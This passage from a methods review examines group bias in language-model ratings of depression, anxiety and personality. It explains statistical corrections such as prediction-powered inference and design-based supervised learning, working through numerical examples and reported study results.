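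A basic prompt asked only for the decision. A guided prompt added a list of signs, such as frequent use of "I" and negative emotion words. A third version also told the model to treat people equally whatever their gender or race and to avoid stereotypes. The researchers ran each version 20 times with different examples.

The table gives the results with one example. The detection rate is the share of people with depression whom the model identified. Balanced accuracy is the average of that rate and the share of people without depression whom the model correctly classified as not depressed.

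| Prompt | Detection rate, men | Detection rate, women | Balanced accuracy, men | Balanced accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | .74 | .81 | .69 | .79 |
| Guided | .80 | .85 | .70 | .78 |
| Guided, with fairness instructions | .78 | .81 | .70 | .77 |

The fairness instructions reduced the gender gap in detection from .07 to .03. The paper's text reports the original gap as statistically significant, but its table gives a p-value of .070. Only 19 men and 23 women had depression, so a gap of .07 amounts to one or two people. With three or five examples, the gap was only .02 even under the basic prompt.

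The paper's fairness measure compares detection rates but not false alarms. The figures above imply that the basic prompt wrongly flagged about 36 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women without depression. With the fairness instructions, the rates were about 38 and 27 per cent, so most of the gap remained.

The instructions did not reliably narrow the racial gaps in balanced accuracy.

| Group | People with depression | One example, basic | One example, fairness | Five examples, basic | Five examples, fairness |
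|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9 of 51 | .84 | .84 | .81 | .74 |
| Hispanic | 3 of 28 | .69 | .68 | .63 | .62 |
| White | 21 of 78 | .66 | .65 | .67 | .62 |

With five examples, the gap in detection between African American and white participants fell from .20 to .14, but balanced accuracy fell for both groups. Only three Hispanic participants had depression, so detecting one more or one fewer case changes that group's detection rate by 33 percentage points. So the study can't show how well the model detects depression in Hispanic people, with or without the instructions.

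Equal detection rates across groups can be misleading. In the same study, Junias and colleagues trained a conventional model with a penalty for performing unequally across groups. It then detected between 98 and 100 per cent of depression cases in all three racial groups, but it also flagged roughly 85 per cent of the people without depression, so its balanced accuracy was only about .57.

### How biased scores distort later analyses

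Researchers often use a model's scores to estimate how common anxiety is, or whether it differs between groups, rather than to make decisions about individuals. Suppose a model labels 5,000 texts from group A and 5,000 from group B, and marks 34 per cent of group A's texts and 46 per cent of group B's as anxious. If human readers would have found anxiety equally often in both groups, the 12-point gap is entirely the model's error. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval would still run from about 10 to 14 points, and labelling more texts would make it narrower without correcting the error.

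*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that a regression gives unbiased results only if the model's errors average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables. Errors unrelated to group can also distort a comparison. Suppose 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another are anxious, and the model gets a random tenth of all labels wrong. It will label 26 and 42 per cent as anxious, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90 per cent accurate gave 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

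### Correcting an average

Human labels for a random sample of the texts can show how far the model's average is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract the model's average error in the labelled sample from its average over the unlabelled texts:

corrected average = model's average over the unlabelled texts − (model's average in the sample − human average in the sample).

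Suppose readers label 500 more texts drawn at random from the same source as the 10,000. The model marks 38 per cent of these as anxious and the readers mark 30 per cent. The model's figure is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 40 − 8, or 32 per cent.

The model marked 38 per cent of the sample as anxious but 40 per cent of the larger collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of anxious texts. The corrected result takes this into account, so it differs from the readers' 30 per cent.

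*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that replacing the model's labels with human ones, wherever human labels exist, can leave bias from the remaining model labels. Here, this replacement would lower the estimate only from 40 to 39.5 per cent.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the corrected average is

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / labelled texts + variance of the model's labels / unlabelled texts).

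If the model and the readers disagree on 80 of the 500 texts, the margin is 3.6 points, compared with 4.0 for the readers' labels alone. The model's 10,000 labels therefore narrow the margin about as much as 130 more human labels would. If they disagreed on only 50 texts, the margin would be 2.8 points.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, use the data to set how much weight to give the model. They report that this method is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. With 80 disagreements, it would give an estimate of 31.2 per cent and a margin of 3.1 points.

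The gain in precision depends on the correlation, r, between the model's scores and the reference scores. If a very large number of texts have model scores and n people also have reference scores, the tuned estimate is about as precise as one based on n / (1 − r²) reference scores. At r = .30, which is typical of the better personality results, 500 questionnaires plus unlimited model ratings give about the same precision as 550 questionnaires. At r = .77, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's and human readers' ratings of headline sentiment, the equivalent would be about 1,230. For a trait that the model can barely detect, the correction is valid but adds too little precision to justify the effort.

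The correction also requires that the model's scores don't depend on the labelled sample, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises. If a researcher rewrites the prompt until the model's scores match the 500 human labels, the model's errors will be smaller in that sample than in other texts. Researchers therefore need a separate set of texts for developing the prompt.

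### Correcting a regression

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, creates a corrected value for each text and uses those values in the regression. First, a statistical model learns from the labelled texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the text. It always makes its predictions for texts it was not trained on. The corrected value of an unlabelled text is its prediction. For a labelled text, it is

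prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability that the text was chosen for labelling.

Suppose the researcher labels one text in 20 at random, and the prediction for one text is .70. If nobody labels it, its value stays at .70. If a reader labels it "not anxious", or 0, its value becomes .70 + (0 − .70) / .05, or −13.3. If the reader labels it "anxious", or 1, its value becomes 6.7. The corrections are this large because each labelled text represents 20 texts.

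These values are right only on average. They make no sense as scores for individuals, since nobody can score −13.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Egami and colleagues therefore list individual classification among the uses their method doesn't cover. A clinic could use the method to estimate how many of its patients are depressed, but not to decide which ones to call.

The researcher must know each text's probability of being selected for labeling, and no text can have a probability of zero. Labeling only the texts that look interesting breaks this rule. The probabilities can differ, so a study can deliberately label more texts from a small group. The 2023 version also requires the model's score to be the outcome of the regression, so it would suit a study of whether men and women differ in extraversion, but not one that uses extraversion to predict how many friends people have.

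Researchers can apply either correction with existing software. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two packages, ppi_py and dsl. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that keeping a model's probability for each answer, rather than only its most likely answer, can affect the precision of the corrected regression.

### When errors differ by group

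Subtracting the same 8 points from both groups in the example would correct the overall average and leave the false gap untouched.

| Share marked as anxious | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, unlabelled texts | 34% | 46% | 40% |
| Model, labelled sample | 32% | 44% | 38% |
| Human readers, labelled sample | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After one overall correction | 26% | 38% | 32% |
| After a separate correction for each group | 32% | 32% | 32% |

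The model overestimates anxiety by 2 points in group A and 14 in group B, so each group needs its own correction. A corrected regression that includes group as an explanatory variable accounts for this difference, provided the study recorded each person's group.

Correcting each group separately is less precise because each correction uses only part of the labelled sample. With 250 labels per group, the corrected gap is zero, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If group B supplied a tenth of the texts, a random sample of 500 would include about 50 from group B, and the margin of error for that group alone would be about 12 points.

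Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, encountered this problem with real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They grouped readers, rather than writers, by age and aimed to estimate each group's average rating. They allowed 200 human ratings per task. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the estimates for readers aged 50 and over were from that group's actual average.

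| Method | Politeness: error | Politeness: ratings from this group | Offensiveness: error | Offensiveness: ratings from this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 11.5 | 0 | 27.9 | 0 |
| Corrected, random sample | 13.6 | 9 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Corrected, more ratings where errors are larger | 11.2 | 12 | 5.2 | 26 |

The correction removed most of a very large error for offensiveness, but nine ratings were too few for politeness, where the corrected estimate was further off than the original. Collecting more ratings from the groups that GPT-5.2 represented worst slightly improved the estimates for the oldest readers, but the average error for offensiveness across all three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points. Telling GPT-5.2 to answer as a member of the age group was no substitute for human ratings, since its error on offensiveness for the oldest readers was 28.4 points.

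### How the corrections perform

The tests closest to psychological rating involve emotion and empathy rather than personality or symptoms. Egami and colleagues used Flan-UL2, an earlier-generation model, to estimate how common various labels were in sets of about 500 texts, and corrected the estimates with 100 expert labels.

| | Emotion | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's labels | 70% | 40% |
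| Typical error, model only | 2.9 points | 24.8 points |
| Typical error, 100 expert labels only | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Typical error, corrected estimate | 3.2 points | 4.7 points |
| 95% intervals containing the true value, model only | 67% | 0% |
| 95% intervals containing the true value, corrected | 94% | 95% |

For empathy, the correction was essential, but the model added nothing beyond the 100 expert labels. For emotion, the uncorrected estimate was slightly closer to the truth on average than the corrected one, because the model's mistakes in the two directions largely cancelled. The uncorrected estimate's confidence intervals were still far too narrow, and a researcher without expert labels would not have known that the mistakes cancelled.

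*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference in regressions on four sets of texts, including product reviews and offensive German posts. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that number, design-based supervised learning usually came closest to the result from labelling every text. But on a set of texts about misinformation it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Prediction-powered inference gave smaller but more consistent improvements over the expert labels alone.

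Licht (2025), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, tested design-based supervised learning as a correction for models' scores of emotional arousal in videos of Canadian parliamentary debates. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, given three scored examples, underestimated men's arousal by .061 and women's by .030. Human raters scored opposition speakers as more aroused than government speakers. The models' scores tended to show the same difference, especially after the correction.

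Existing methods would be enough for a similar test of personality scores. Researchers could take a dataset in which everyone has completed a questionnaire, hide most of the answers, use the rest to correct the model's scores, and check how often the confidence intervals contain the true gender or age gap.

### Errors in the human labels

Both corrections move the estimate toward the reference measure, even where that measure is wrong. If the reference comes from readers who share the model's bias against a group's way of writing, the correction will leave that bias in place. If the reference is a questionnaire on which one group underrates itself, the corrected estimate will also be too low for that group.

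Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured the problem on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks. They estimated how being logged in relates to making attacks, and treated the judgement of a separate panel of crowdworkers as the truth. With an automatic classifier's labels, the estimated regression coefficient was off by .39 from the true value of −1.42. Correcting the labels with the majority label of two crowdworkers reduced the error only to .33, and none of the confidence intervals contained the true value. In their simulations, a majority vote failed because both labellers made mistakes on the same difficult texts.

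Their solution is to have a better judge review some of the human labels. Crowdworkers labelled a random tenth of the comments, and the panel also judged about a quarter of those. They used the panel's verdicts to correct the crowdworkers' labels, then used the corrected labels to correct the classifier, which reduced the error to about .01. A depression study could follow the same plan, with a model scoring everyone's diary, a random sample completing a screening questionnaire and some of that sample having a clinical interview. But Chew and Williams found that any bias in the final judge remains in the result.

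*Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) presents a different method, which tolerates human errors only if they are unrelated to the variables under study, so it can't remove a bias against one group. The method also assumes that the labellers relied only on the text, which rules out labels from self-reports and clinical interviews.

### Adjusting each person's score

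Someone who has to act on individual scores might correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each group. In the earlier hiring example, group B scored half a standard deviation too low, so adding that amount to every group B score would make the pass rates equal.

The adjustment should match the reference measure rather than give every group the same average. Women in the Facebook study rated themselves higher than men on neuroticism, and forcing equal averages would erase that difference.

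A fixed adjustment corrects a group's average score but leaves the ranking within the group unchanged. In Rai and colleagues' study, predictions of depression tracked questionnaire scores much less closely for Black users than for White users, and a fixed adjustment could not correct that difference.

Correcting scores by group can also give too little back to the people the model penalised. If a model penalises AAVE and only one in five texts by Black writers is in AAVE, as in the earlier example, adding the average penalty back for all Black writers restores only a fifth of what those who wrote in AAVE lost, and raises the scores of the others, who lost nothing. Adjusting for dialect would be more accurate, but it requires a reliable way to recognise the dialect.

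Adjusting by group also requires knowing each person's gender, age or race. People may not want to disclose this, and models often guess race wrongly from names. The size of the adjustment is uncertain too. With reference scores for 100 people in each group and a correlation of .40, the estimated difference in bias between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so an adjustment of half a standard deviation could be far too large or too small. Researchers should test the adjustment on people whose data they didn't use to calculate it.

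US law largely rules out group-specific score corrections in hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to set different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before then, the US Employment Service had reported some applicants' results as percentiles within their own racial group. A personality score that helps to select applicants would very probably count as an employment-related test. The provision doesn't apply to research, where group-specific corrections change an estimate rather than anyone's individual result. Employers may still change the test for everyone, for example by choosing a model or prompt with smaller group errors, or by not scoring personality from text.
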